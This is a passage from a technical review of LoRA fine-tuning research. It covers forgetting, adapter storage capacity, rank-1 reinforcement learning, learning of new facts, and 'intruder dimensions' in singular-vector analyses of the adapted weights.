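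Sliwa and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. Ordinary LoRA ended with 24.8% on GSM8K and 60.9% on the general tests. LaLoRA ended with 24.0% and 64.9%, which is 0.8 points lower on GSM8K but four points higher on the general tests. A penalty that treated all weights alike kept general accuracy at 65.7% but reached only 18.4% on GSM8K. At weaker settings, however, this uniform penalty reached 24.8% and 63.3%, close to LaLoRA's 25.3% and 63.5%. LaLoRA's sensitivity estimates therefore helped most when the penalty was strong.

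In the simplest version of LaLoRA, Sliwa and colleagues compute Fᵢ before training, when the gradient for A is zero, so the penalty applies only to B. The gradient formulas from the previous section imply that the penalty tends to be largest for pairs that read general text strongly and whose output would affect the model's predictions on that text. So how much an adapter forgets depends on how it responds to text outside its task, as well as on how many pairs it has.

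### Capacity in bits

Thinking Machines judged LoRA's learning more favourably than Biderman and colleagues did. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, for one pass each over an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset. They tuned the learning rate for each condition and measured the loss instead of benchmark scores.

High-rank adapters followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind earliest. After that, their loss kept falling, but more slowly. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found a similar pattern on a clinical note-writing task. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up.

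In Thinking Machines' interpretation, an adapter falls behind when it runs out of capacity. Tan, Du and Feng measured that capacity in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) by training adapters to memorise random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another. If the trained model gives a sequence probability p, an ideal compression program using that model would need −log₂ p bits to encode it. The adapter has stored 704 bits minus that amount.

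On a model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter. Adapters on all the matrices stored 3.40 bits per trainable parameter at rank 16 and 2.39 at rank 1. Total storage grew with rank r roughly as r^1.13, slightly faster than the number of trainable parameters. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) also relates memorisation to rank by a power law, but measures memorisation by the fall in loss on the memorised text. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues' rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter and were still improving when training stopped.

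These figures help reconcile Thinking Machines' results with those of Biderman and colleagues. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could store about 1.3 billion bits. Thinking Machines estimate that memorising typical text takes about one bit per token. On that estimate, 20 billion tokens of pretraining data contain about 16 times as much information as the adapter can hold, while the 73 million tokens of code instructions fit easily. The estimate overstates what the task requires, because a model can get better at writing code without memorising all of its training data. But it is consistent with LoRA falling behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets and being able to keep up on smaller ones.

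How much an adapter learns also depends on which matrices it modifies. In Thinking Machines' tests, rank-256 adapters on attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on MLP matrices, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters didn't help further. Tan and colleagues also found that MLP adapters stored random sequences better than attention adapters did. At about 37,000 parameters, MLP adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter and attention adapters 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the figures were 2.27 and 0.53, although the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate. One possible reason is that an MLP adapter changes a token's vector directly, while an attention adapter acts through attention weights and averages over earlier tokens.

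Tan and colleagues also tested whether storage depends on features that the model learned in pretraining. They attached a rank-16 adapter to a frozen network with random weights, where it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. But the random network's outputs were too small to make any token very likely. When they added one trainable number to scale up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 for a pretrained network with the same addition.

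The random network had no readers built by pretraining, so its adapter can't have relied on them. The adapter may have used random features in the frozen weights, so the result isn't clear evidence of new readers as defined earlier. It does show that adapters can learn arbitrary associations without useful features to reroute, though they may work differently when such features are available.

### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

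In the policy-gradient reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines tested, the model produces several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. On GSM8K and the harder MATH problem set, rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. On a larger maths dataset with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved almost identically. In both cases the model's written reasoning grew longer and included more backtracking and checking.

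Thinking Machines explain this by counting the information in the rewards. The update from one answer is the product of two things:

- the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which depends on the model and the answer but not on how the program scores it
- the advantage, a single number for how far the answer's reward exceeds the average for that problem

So information about which answers are correct can reach the update only through the advantage. If answers are graded right or wrong, this is at most about one bit per answer. Training on 10,000 MATH problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store nearly 19 times as much information as the rewards contain.

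The count applies to information about the reward, though, and an adapter can store other things. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter with supervised learning on correct answers and with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. They included some training questions whose answers were random codes the model could not work out. Supervised learning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most 10 of the 1,536 sampled answers were correct, so the reward had very little to reinforce.

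On arithmetic problems the model could already usually solve, GRPO did store some details of individual examples. Each rewarded sample contained the whole answer, and training made that answer more likely. Policy-gradient learning therefore works mainly on behaviour the model already produces at least sometimes, which fits the rerouting view.

The success of rank-1 adapters is weaker evidence for rerouting than it may seem, because adapting seven matrices in each of 32 layers still gives Llama-3.1-8B 224 reading directions. The bit count doesn't rule out new readers either, since at one bit per coordinate, 320,000 bits could specify about 78 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

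### Training problems that more rank does not fix

Thinking Machines found that, on 10,000 reasoning examples, a large batch size (the number of examples per training step) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. They think this is probably because the product BA is harder to optimise than a full matrix. The gap may matter little in practice, since both methods did best with small batches.

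Slow movement of the reading directions might contribute. Thinking Machines point out that the number of steps needed to substantially change A depends on the size of its initial entries divided by its learning rate. With 4,096 inputs, their initialization gives the entries of A a scale of 1/64, about 0.016. Adam moves each entry by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.0002 an entry needs about 80 steps in the same direction to move that far. One pass over 10,000 examples takes 313 steps at a batch size of 32, but only 40 at a batch size of 256. Unless the learning rate rises, large batches could leave A close to its random start.

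The scaling factor α also affects training, although it doesn't change which updates an adapter can represent, because B can absorb any constant factor. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues got much better results on code with α = 512 than with 256 or 32, at every learning rate they tried. They suspect that some earlier studies saw no benefit from higher ranks because those studies didn't raise α along with the rank. Thinking Machines used α = 32 at every rank and couldn't improve on it. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree, but a poor choice of α can evidently be mistaken for the effect of a low rank.

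Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, tried to remove such effects by changing the optimiser so that LoRA's steps resemble those of full fine-tuning. They identify several differences between the two:

- **Simultaneous updates.** When A and B change together, the adapter changes by an extra term, the product of the two changes. LoFT updates one matrix at a time.
- **Scale.** Doubling A and halving B leaves BA the same but changes the next step. LoFT rescales the gradients so that a step in B changes the weights by the part of the full gradient that lies in the span of A's rows.
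- **Outdated averages.** Adam keeps running averages of past gradients. B's averages depend on what the rows of A read at the time. If a row of A has since turned from one input direction to another, the old average keeps changing B as though the row still read the first direction. LoFT corrects the averages whenever A or B moves.

With these changes, LoFT has no α to tune. In a simulation where the ideal update had rank 8, LoFT nearly matched full fine-tuning, while ordinary LoRA was much slower. But Tastan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for full fine-tuning and used that rate for every method, which puts ordinary LoRA at a disadvantage if its best rate is usually about ten times higher.

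On eight commonsense tests, LoFT at rank 2 averaged 73.96% with LLaMA-7B, compared with 73.57% for ordinary LoRA at rank 16. With LLaMA2-7B, LoFT averaged 74.88% at rank 1, compared with 68.69% for LoRA at rank 16. That LoRA run may have been badly tuned, because it scored only 50.09% on one of the tests, a set of yes-or-no questions, and its average was lower than with the older LLaMA-7B. With LLaMA3-8B and both methods at rank 16, LoFT averaged 85.63% and LoRA 84.97%.

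*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. Of the 64 studies of LoRA variants it reviewed, fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. Lee, Ko and colleagues then tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants, including LoFT, for maths problems on Qwen3-0.6B. At rank 128, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another.

One of the nine was LoRA-GA, which starts the adapter from the SVD of a full gradient, so the result also gives some reason to doubt the large gains that other studies report for such starting points. Lee and colleagues note that the method of Zhang, Liu and Chen still had an advantage of about 2% in a test that searched learning rates thoroughly.

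The comparison makes it likely that much of the reported difference between LoRA variants comes from tuning. LoFT could still help at very low ranks, where Tastan and colleagues' results are most striking.

### Storing new facts

Experiments on new facts make it clearer how much information an adapter has to learn. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used up to 3,000 questions that the model had never answered correctly, then tested it on the same questions. It answered all 500 correctly in one run and 98% of 3,000 in another.

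The adapter has only 96 pairs, one for each of three matrices in 32 layers, so it can't have a separate reader for each fact. The frozen model already produces different activations for different questions, and the adapter presumably responds to combinations of these. The adapter also had plenty of storage. At 2 bits each, its 1.8 million parameters could hold about 3.5 million bits, or more than 1,000 bits per fact, while picking an answer from a million candidates takes only about 20 bits.

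Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 new facts. When they added ten facts the model already knew for every new one, the share of new facts it learned fell to 48%. The known facts should have needed little extra storage, and the researchers attribute the fall to slower convergence, since ten epochs were not enough to learn everything. When they instead added ten paraphrases of each new question, the model learned 99% of the new facts.

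Learning new facts also damaged old knowledge. After training on 3,000 new facts alone, the model did better on 22.2% of all 21,036 questions, including those it had trained on, and worse on 23.5%. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the time, but after training on only ten facts it never declined, and it named the French town Alençon 9,393 times.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ranks from 2 to 1,024 on two 8-billion-parameter models. One task was to memorise a list of invented names and phone numbers. Higher ranks could learn longer lists, and at any given rank accuracy fell as the list grew. Back and colleagues describe this as a finite capacity, but it seems to be well below what the adapters could store. A ten-digit number contains about 33 bits, and a 20,000-token list holds roughly a thousand entries, or 33,000 bits. At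 2 bits per parameter, storing them would take fewer than 20,000 parameters, and even a rank-2 adapter on a model of this size normally has several hundred thousand. The drop in accuracy more likely comes from the training setup, which they kept fixed as the list grew.

Another experiment suggests that storage wasn't the problem. Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone list among several small adapters and always activated the right one for each question. The small adapters did much better than one large adapter with the same total number of parameters. Choosing the right adapter gives the model some information, but far less than the phone numbers contain. The large adapter probably had more trouble keeping the entries apart, or needed longer training to do so.

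Back and colleagues found that the lowest ranks stored the most per parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose with rank. The difference may come from how they measured storage. Back and colleagues divided the longest list an adapter could learn to a set accuracy by its number of parameters. This measure doesn't count the spare capacity of a large adapter that can already learn the longest list in the test.

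### Readers, storage or speed

The evidence for a storage limit is strongest in continued pretraining, where the data contain far more information than the adapter can hold. A storage limit explains the results on code instructions less well. A rank-64 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 160 million parameters and could store about 320 million bits, over four times the estimated content of the 73-million-token dataset. Yet it scored 0.417 at epoch 4, while a rank-256 adapter scored 0.498. A simple lack of storage seems unlikely to explain this gap, although Tan and colleagues' capacity figures come from much longer training and an adapter may not reach them in a few epochs.

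The task may need more than 64 pairs in some matrices, or training may have failed to find a good rank-64 solution. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because raising the rank adds pairs and parameters and also changes the course of training. Full fine-tuning produces updates of much higher rank in these models, but it may do so even when a low-rank update would work.

The evidence that slow or poorly tuned training causes LoRA's shortfalls is more direct than the evidence for a shortage of readers. The large-batch gap persists at any rank, known facts slow the learning of new ones, and changing α or the learning rate can remove apparent differences. None of these comparisons examined what the rows of A respond to, so a shortage of readers remains mostly a conjecture. The rank-1 results suggest that a few pairs are enough for some tasks, but they don't show whether those pairs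 read anything new.

Adapters with equal scores can also have learned in different ways. In Tan and colleagues' arithmetic test, supervised learning and GRPO both brought the same adapter to about 94% to 96% accuracy, but the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples with supervised learning and about 57 with GRPO.

A higher score doesn't always mean the adapter stored the answers. After Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on ten new facts, it consistently gave correct answers to 111 questions it had never got right, most of which were not in the training data. In 21% of these cases, the original model had declined to answer, so it may already have contained the answer. In 27%, the right answer happened to be one that the adapted model now gave far too often.

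## What the weights show: intruder dimensions

Several studies have decomposed the trained weights to see how many directions training changed, which benchmark scores don't measure. Biderman and colleagues did this for full fine-tuning, using the Llama-2-7B checkpoints from their continued pretraining on Python code. They computed the SVD of the change ΔW in each matrix and counted the singular directions needed to account for 90% of the variance (the sum of the squared singular values).

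In a query matrix from layer 26, the pretrained and fine-tuned weights each needed about 2,000 of 4,096 directions, and the change between them had a similar spectrum apart from its scale. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the changes had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA adapter. The ranks rose with further training, and were higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle.

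Learning Python may not take 2,000 directions per matrix, because much of the measured rank could come from many small changes that do nothing for the task. Biderman and colleagues got similar spectra by adding a little random noise to a weight matrix. They also point out that shorter instruction tuning might produce lower-rank changes.

### Adapters that use less than their rank

An adapter's nominal rank can be higher than the number of directions it effectively uses. One measure of that number is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If a rank-16 update has 16 equal singular values, its stable rank is 16. If it has one singular value of 4 and fifteen of 1, its stable rank is 31/16, or about 1.9.

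In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters for two sizes of RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks. They tried ranks from 1 to the full width of the layer and chose the best learning rate for each. The stable rank of BA grew much more slowly than the nominal rank and stayed within a narrow range. They suspect optimisation is the cause, since a high-rank adapter could represent a more even update.

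Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the scaling factor α also affects the effective rank of LoRA's updates, which measures how evenly their singular values are distributed. RoBERTa-base has a width of 768, so a rank-768 adapter can represent any change to its square matrices. This adapter's updates had an effective rank above 100 with α = 2r and below 50 with α fixed at 8, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning. So LoRA's updates were more concentrated than those of full fine-tuning even when the rank limit didn't restrict them.

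A low stable rank doesn't prove that the weaker directions are unused. Conangla Planes's example showed that the strongest direction in an update may be one that the task never activates.

### How to find an intruder dimension

Measures like these reduce an update to one number. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked at individual singular vectors of the whole fine-tuned matrix and checked whether each had a counterpart in the pretrained matrix. A singular vector is an **intruder dimension** if its cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a threshold ε. Their algorithm works as follows:

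1. Compute the SVD of the pretrained matrix W and of the fine-tuned matrix W′.
2. Take the k strongest left singular vectors of W′, usually with k = 10.
3. Compare each of them with all the left singular vectors of W, ignoring signs, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if its highest similarity is below ε.
5. Repeat this for every matrix in the model and add up the counts.

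For example, with ε = 0.5, a vector whose best match has a similarity of 0.97 is an old direction that has barely moved, while one whose best match has a similarity of 0.1 is an intruder.

They applied this to RoBERTa-base models they had fine-tuned on six classification tasks, with adapters of rank 1 to 64. They also used the Llama-2-7B models Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and maths, and several public LLaMA-7B models trained to follow instructions.

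The RoBERTa adapters consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16, and the Llama-2-7B adapters had them at ranks up to at least 256. The fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. Their strongest singular vectors each had a close pretrained counterpart with a similar singular value. A rank-2048 adapter trained on maths had no intruders, and its results closely resembled those of full fine-tuning.

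Intruders develop gradually. In the RoBERTa adapters, an intruder's singular value grew during training, moving it up the ranking, while its direction kept changing. The number of intruders barely varied with the random seed. Training on more data increased their number at rank 8 but not at rank 1.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested four variants of LoRA on one of the RoBERTa tasks:

- AdaLoRA, which redistributes rank between matrices during training
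- LoRA+, which gives A and B different learning rates
- PiSSA, which starts A and B at the strongest singular directions of W
- VeRA, which freezes random versions of A and B and trains only scaling factors

All four produced intruder dimensions, but usually very few at rank 64. PiSSA produced many, perhaps because it starts by modifying W's main directions.

Freezing A had a much larger effect. When they fixed A at random rows with all singular values equal to 1 and trained only B, the number of intruders fell sharply. They attribute this to matrix multiplication, which exaggerates the differences between strong and weak directions. If A and B each have singular values of 3 and 1, and their strong directions line up, the product has singular values of 9 and 1. If A's singular values are both 1, the product keeps B's 3 and 1. Training A therefore seems to encourage intruders by concentrating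 the update in fewer directions, whatever A learns to read.

### Rank, learning rate and base model

Lower learning rates may also explain why adapters had fewer intruders at higher ranks. In the main RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to 2r but held the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024. The learning rate therefore fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64, so the weights of a rank-64 adapter moved in much smaller steps. In a separate test at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders.

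Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, kept the learning rate at 0.0002 while varying the rank, also with α = 2r, and found the opposite trend. They trained adapters for Mistral-7B on maths and measured the share of adapted matrices with at least one intruder. It rose from 49% at rank 8 to 66% at rank 64 and 91% at rank 256. At rank 256, changing the learning rate moved the share across its whole range:

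| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

The base model mattered almost as much. With the same recipe at rank 256, no matrices in OLMo-2-7B had intruders, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Mamba-2.8b, a language model without attention, 45% of matrices had them. Within the range of ranks that people normally use, a low rank is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for intruders. They may still disappear at very high ranks, as in the rank-2048 adapter, if training spreads the update widely enough.

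### Intruders and new readers

The published algorithm finds intruder dimensions by comparing left singular vectors, which are the directions a weight matrix writes. It does not compare the directions the matrix reads, so an intruder dimension is not necessarily a new reader.

Suppose the strongest pair in a 4096 by 4096 matrix reads v₁, writes u₁ and has strength 1. An adapter adds a pair with strength 3 that also reads v₁ but writes along b, an even mixture of all the pretrained writing directions. The input v₁ now produces roughly u₁ + 3b, whose cosine with u₁ is about 0.33. The algorithm counts the new strongest pair as an intruder, although it reads nearly the same direction as the old one.

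The algorithm can also miss a new reading direction. If the added pair reads an even mixture of all the pretrained reading directions and writes along u₁, the strongest writing direction stays close to u₁. The algorithm then finds no intruder dimension, even though the matrix now responds strongly to an input direction that it previously had no special response to.

A second complication is that an intruder is usually a new mixture of pretrained directions. The left singular vectors of a square matrix form a complete set of axes for its output space, so any direction an adapter writes in is some combination of them. In a space of n dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all n axes has a cosine of 1/√n with each. For n = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a vector can be nearly at right angles to every pretrained direction and still be a combination of them.

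Matrices that aren't square are an exception on their larger side. In Llama-2-7B, an MLP's up matrix takes 4,096 inputs and produces 11,008 outputs, so W can write to at most 4,096 dimensions of the output space, and an adapter can write outside them. The down matrix has the opposite shape, so at least 6,912 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output, and an adapter could read from those.

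The mixture doesn't have to be broad, either. An even mixture of just five pretrained directions has a cosine of 0.45 with each, which is low enough to count as an intruder at ε = 0.5. Suppose the algorithm compared reading directions instead, and that W had five singular values of 10 and 4,091 of 1. Two of the possible intruders would be:

- an even mixture of the five strongest reading directions, to which W already responds with strength 10
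- an even mixture of all 4,096, to which W responds with strength 1.06, the same as its typical response to a random direction

Only the second would be a candidate for a new reader. The length of Wv can distinguish the two, which cosine similarity can't do at this threshold.

A small change can also turn singular vectors a long way if their singular values are close together. For example, adding 0.05 to both zero entries of the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) turns its strongest writing direction by 42 degrees, although the matrix still does almost the same thing. A classical theorem guarantees that a group of leading singular vectors stays roughly in place if the update is weaker than half the gap between their singular values and the next one. Xie and Alanwar checked this condition on 9,840 adapted matrices, and none met it.

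Oddly, full fine-tuning and LoRA had very similar distributions of intruders in the models trained on code when Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the ten strongest directions. They attribute this to the large difference between code and ordinary text. The same kind of turning may also explain it, if many weak singular vectors with nearly equal singular values swapped and mixed.

### The strength at which an intruder appears

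Shuttleworth and colleagues noted that adding a random direction to W should create an intruder if it is stronger than W's largest singular value. Xie and Alanwar looked for the exact strength needed. They used the theory of spiked matrices, which describes the effect of adding a single direction, the spike, to a large matrix. A weak spike doesn't produce a distinct singular vector, but above a critical strength, a new singular value separates from the rest, and its singular vector points partly along the spike.

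Let the spike be θuvᵀ, with strength θ, writing direction u and reading direction v. Whether the new matrix has a singular value λ above all the old ones depends on how u and v overlap with W's singular vectors. If u and v point in random directions, their squared overlaps are all about equal and the cross terms average out. The condition then simplifies to D(λ) = 1/θ², where

φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

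D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

Here the σᵢ are W's singular values, p is the smaller dimension of W and c is the smaller dimension divided by the larger. For a square matrix, c = 1 and D is simply φ². As z increases beyond the largest singular value, D(z) falls towards zero. The equation therefore has a solution only if θ is large enough, and the critical strength is

θ_c = 1/√D(z₀)

with z₀ slightly above σ₁. The calculation can't use σ₁ itself, because the first term of φ would be infinite there.

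For example, suppose a 4096 by 4096 matrix W has one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.5. With z₀ = 1.01, φ is about 1.32 and θ_c is about 0.76. A spike can therefore overtake W's strongest pair even if the spike is weaker, because the new singular vector also gains some strength from the many old pairs that overlap with the spike.

To apply this to a trained adapter, Xie and Alanwar multiplied the whole update by a factor t, so that t = 1 is the adapter as trained. An intruder should appear when the strongest direction in the update reaches θ_c, which happens at

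t\* = θ_c / ((α/r) σ₁(BA))

They tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models, covering 9,840 matrices. For each matrix they tried 25 values of t and recorded the first one that produced an intruder among the ten strongest left singular vectors, with ε = 0.5. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the recorded value for 82% of the matrices.

That success rate is less impressive when compared with simpler predictions. Using an adapter's median measured threshold as the prediction for all its matrices came within a factor of two for 83% of them. That median requires measuring the thresholds first, and it doesn't show which matrices are more vulnerable. Using W's largest singular value, σ₁, instead of θ_c requires no threshold measurements and came within a factor of two for 71%. It also ranked the matrices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted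 and measured thresholds, compared with 0.66 for the formula. The formula also depends somewhat on the choice of z₀. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ typically changed θ_c by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, and by more in two of the models.

Xie and Alanwar got much better results by adding a second estimate, with z₀ just above the main body of singular values. They added it because some matrices have a few isolated singular values far above the rest, and an intruder can enter the top ten without exceeding them. The geometric mean of the two estimates was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. They chose this combination after seeing results from their own adapters, but on six adapters that other people had trained, the figure was 99.7%.

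In the simpler task of comparing a matrix that had an intruder at t = 1 with one that didn't, the original formula also correctly identified the more vulnerable matrix about 89% of the time.

### Concentrated and spread-out updates

In the clearest test of the explanation, Xie and Alanwar applied five artificial updates to each of about 24 matrices from Qwen2.5-7B. The five updates to each matrix had the same Frobenius norm, 2θ_c, but different shapes and positions.

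| Artificial update | First intruder |
|---|---|
| One direction, random position | At t = 0.5, as predicted |
| 16 directions, random position | At about t = 1.5 |
| One direction, along W's strongest directions | None at any strength |
| Several directions, along W's strongest directions | None at any strength |
| One direction, along weaker directions of W | None, but a new large singular value at t = 0.5 |

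Strengthening a weak existing pair can lift it into the top ten, but it isn't an intruder because its singular vector already has a pretrained counterpart. An intruder forms only if the update is strong and points in a direction that doesn't match any single pretrained direction.

Simple arithmetic explains the effect of spreading. If an update with norm N consists of k equally strong directions, each has strength N/√k. For a norm of 2θ_c:

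| Number of equal directions | Strength of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2θ_c |
| 16 | 0.5θ_c |
| 385 | 0.1θ_c |

A single direction is well past the threshold. With 16 directions, each is at half the threshold, so the update has to double before any of them crosses it. In the experiment, intruders appeared somewhat sooner, at about t = 1.5, because 16 directions added together don't behave quite like 16 separate spikes. With 385 directions, the update has to grow about tenfold.

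Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the same data and number of steps as their adapters. The changes were effectively spread over about 385 directions per matrix in Qwen and 345 in Llama. After excluding the part of each change along W's strongest directions, they found the strongest remaining direction typically at 0.005θ_c in Qwen and 0.008θ_c in Llama. Only 0.5% of Qwen's matrices had an intruder, and none of Llama's did.

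They conclude that full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its changes out, but this may be only part of the reason. If 385 directions each had strength 0.005θ_c, their combined norm would be about 0.1θ_c, which would be far below the threshold even if training had put all of it into one direction. So unless most of the change lay along W's strongest directions, full fine-tuning must also have made a smaller overall change than the one in the example. That would be consistent with the lower learning rates people use for full fine-tuning, and with the rank-256 Mistral adapter that had no intruders at a learning rate of 0.000025.

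If size and concentration are what matter, full fine-tuning should sometimes produce intruders too. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with several kinds of adapter on a language model, RoBERTa-base, and an image classifier, ViT-Base. Full fine-tuning produced some of the fewest intruders in RoBERTa-base, in line with earlier results, but some of the most in ViT-Base on both image datasets tested. Full fine-tuning therefore commonly avoids intruders in language models, but it doesn't avoid them in every model.

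Cadenhead and colleagues also tested chaining, which means merging a trained adapter into the weights and then training a new one on the same task. In all three of their comparisons, chaining produced more intruders than training a single adapter of the same type. A chain can reach a higher total rank than a single adapter, so this is more evidence that a higher rank doesn't by itself prevent intruders.

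### Early intruders and the strongest reading direction

Trained adapters tend to produce intruders at lower strengths than the formula predicts. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the typical strength needed was lower by a factor of 1.2 in Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 in Llama and OLMo-2. It was lower than predicted in 22 of 24 adapters. Xie and Alanwar call this an anti-alignment bias, because training seems to steer updates away from the directions W already uses.

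In the paper's own analysis of 3,992 matrices, the measured threshold was typically 0.80 times the prediction, which assumed that the update's strongest direction was randomly positioned relative to W. Using the measured overlaps between that direction and W raised the ratio to 0.90, and allowing any of the adapter's r directions to cross the threshold first raised it to 0.95. This suggests that only about half of the gap came from the position of the strongest direction, and much of the rest came from having several directions that could become intruders.

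A study of what adapters read seems at first to point the other way. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, examined adapters on value matrices. For each one they took v₁, the top right singular vector of the pretrained matrix, which is the direction it reads most strongly. They then measured how much of v₁ lies in the space that the adapter reads:

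alignment = (d/r) ‖Πv₁‖²

Here d is the input dimension and Π projects a vector onto the row space of the update. With the factor d/r, a random r-dimensional subspace scores 1 on average. The trained adapters consistently scored above 1. At ranks 8 and 32 the score rose during training, which Koubbi and colleagues describe as "locking on" to the dominant pretrained direction.

This is direct evidence about reading directions, and it suggests that the adapter reuses existing readers rather than creating new ones. One plausible cause is that the activations entering a value matrix often have a large component along v₁, which would pull the rows of A towards v₁ during training.

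A score above 1 can still mean a small overlap. For a rank-8 adapter with 4,096 inputs, a score of 5 means that the adapter's row space contains only about 1% of the squared length of v₁. The measure also treats all directions in the row space equally, so it doesn't show whether the strongest part of the adapter reads v₁ or a minor part does.

The two findings are compatible, as Xie and Alanwar point out, because they measure different things. An adapter can read v₁ more than chance would predict and still write in new directions, as in the earlier example with u₁ + 3b. One of its pairs can also read v₁ while others read and write elsewhere.

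The thresholds make an extreme form of locking on unlikely, at least in the adapters that produced early intruders. Suppose an adapter's strongest pair read only v₁ and wrote in a random direction. Because W already responds to v₁, the pair would need a strength of at least √3σ₁, about 1.7 times W's largest singular value, to bring the cosine with u₁ below 0.5. The formula for θ_c never gives much more than σ₁, so these intruders would appear later than the formula predicts.

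Intruders could arrive early even if the adapters read nothing new. A pair that read one of W's weaker directions, such as v₅₀₀, and wrote in a random direction would have less existing output to outweigh, so it could form an intruder at a lower strength. It would send information that W already reads to a new output direction. To distinguish this from a new reader, researchers would need to measure how strongly W responds to each right singular vector of the same updates.

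## Interventions: what intruder dimensions do to the model

To test whether intruder dimensions affect the model's behaviour, Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in the models they had decomposed, then weakened the intruders and measured it again. For Llama-2-7B, they used the general tests from Biderman and colleagues and the loss on text resembling the pretraining data. For RoBERTa-base, they used a pseudo-loss, computed by hiding each token of a pretraining text in turn and measuring how badly the model predicts it.

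### Forgetting at equal accuracy

To check whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models with similar accuracy on the new task. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% and adapters of rank 1 to 64 reached 86.8% to 87.4%. Full fine-tuning still forgot more on all six tasks. Accuracies were less similar on some other tasks, such as the WinoGrande pronoun puzzles, where full fine-tuning scored 65.8% and the rank-64 adapter scored 62.1%.

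LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning in forgetting less depends on the learning rate. In the rank-8 tests, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, although accuracy on MNLI ended up similar. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 instead of 2r had a similar effect on high-rank adapters.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, varied the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2-small, they found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. Llama-2-7B trained on maths gave the same result. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as Biderman and colleagues had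 found. So LoRA may forget less partly because of how people choose learning rates.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found a similar sensitivity when comparing LoRA with other kinds of adapter. LoRA forgot the least in most settings, but it forgot the most in one setting on a Qwen model, where tuning for task performance had selected an unusually high learning rate for it.

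In the MNLI runs, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a Spearman correlation of 0.971, so their rank orders were nearly the same. For the Llama-2-7B models, the correlation was 0.59. The correlations between intruders and task accuracy were −0.34 and −0.32, and neither was statistically significant.

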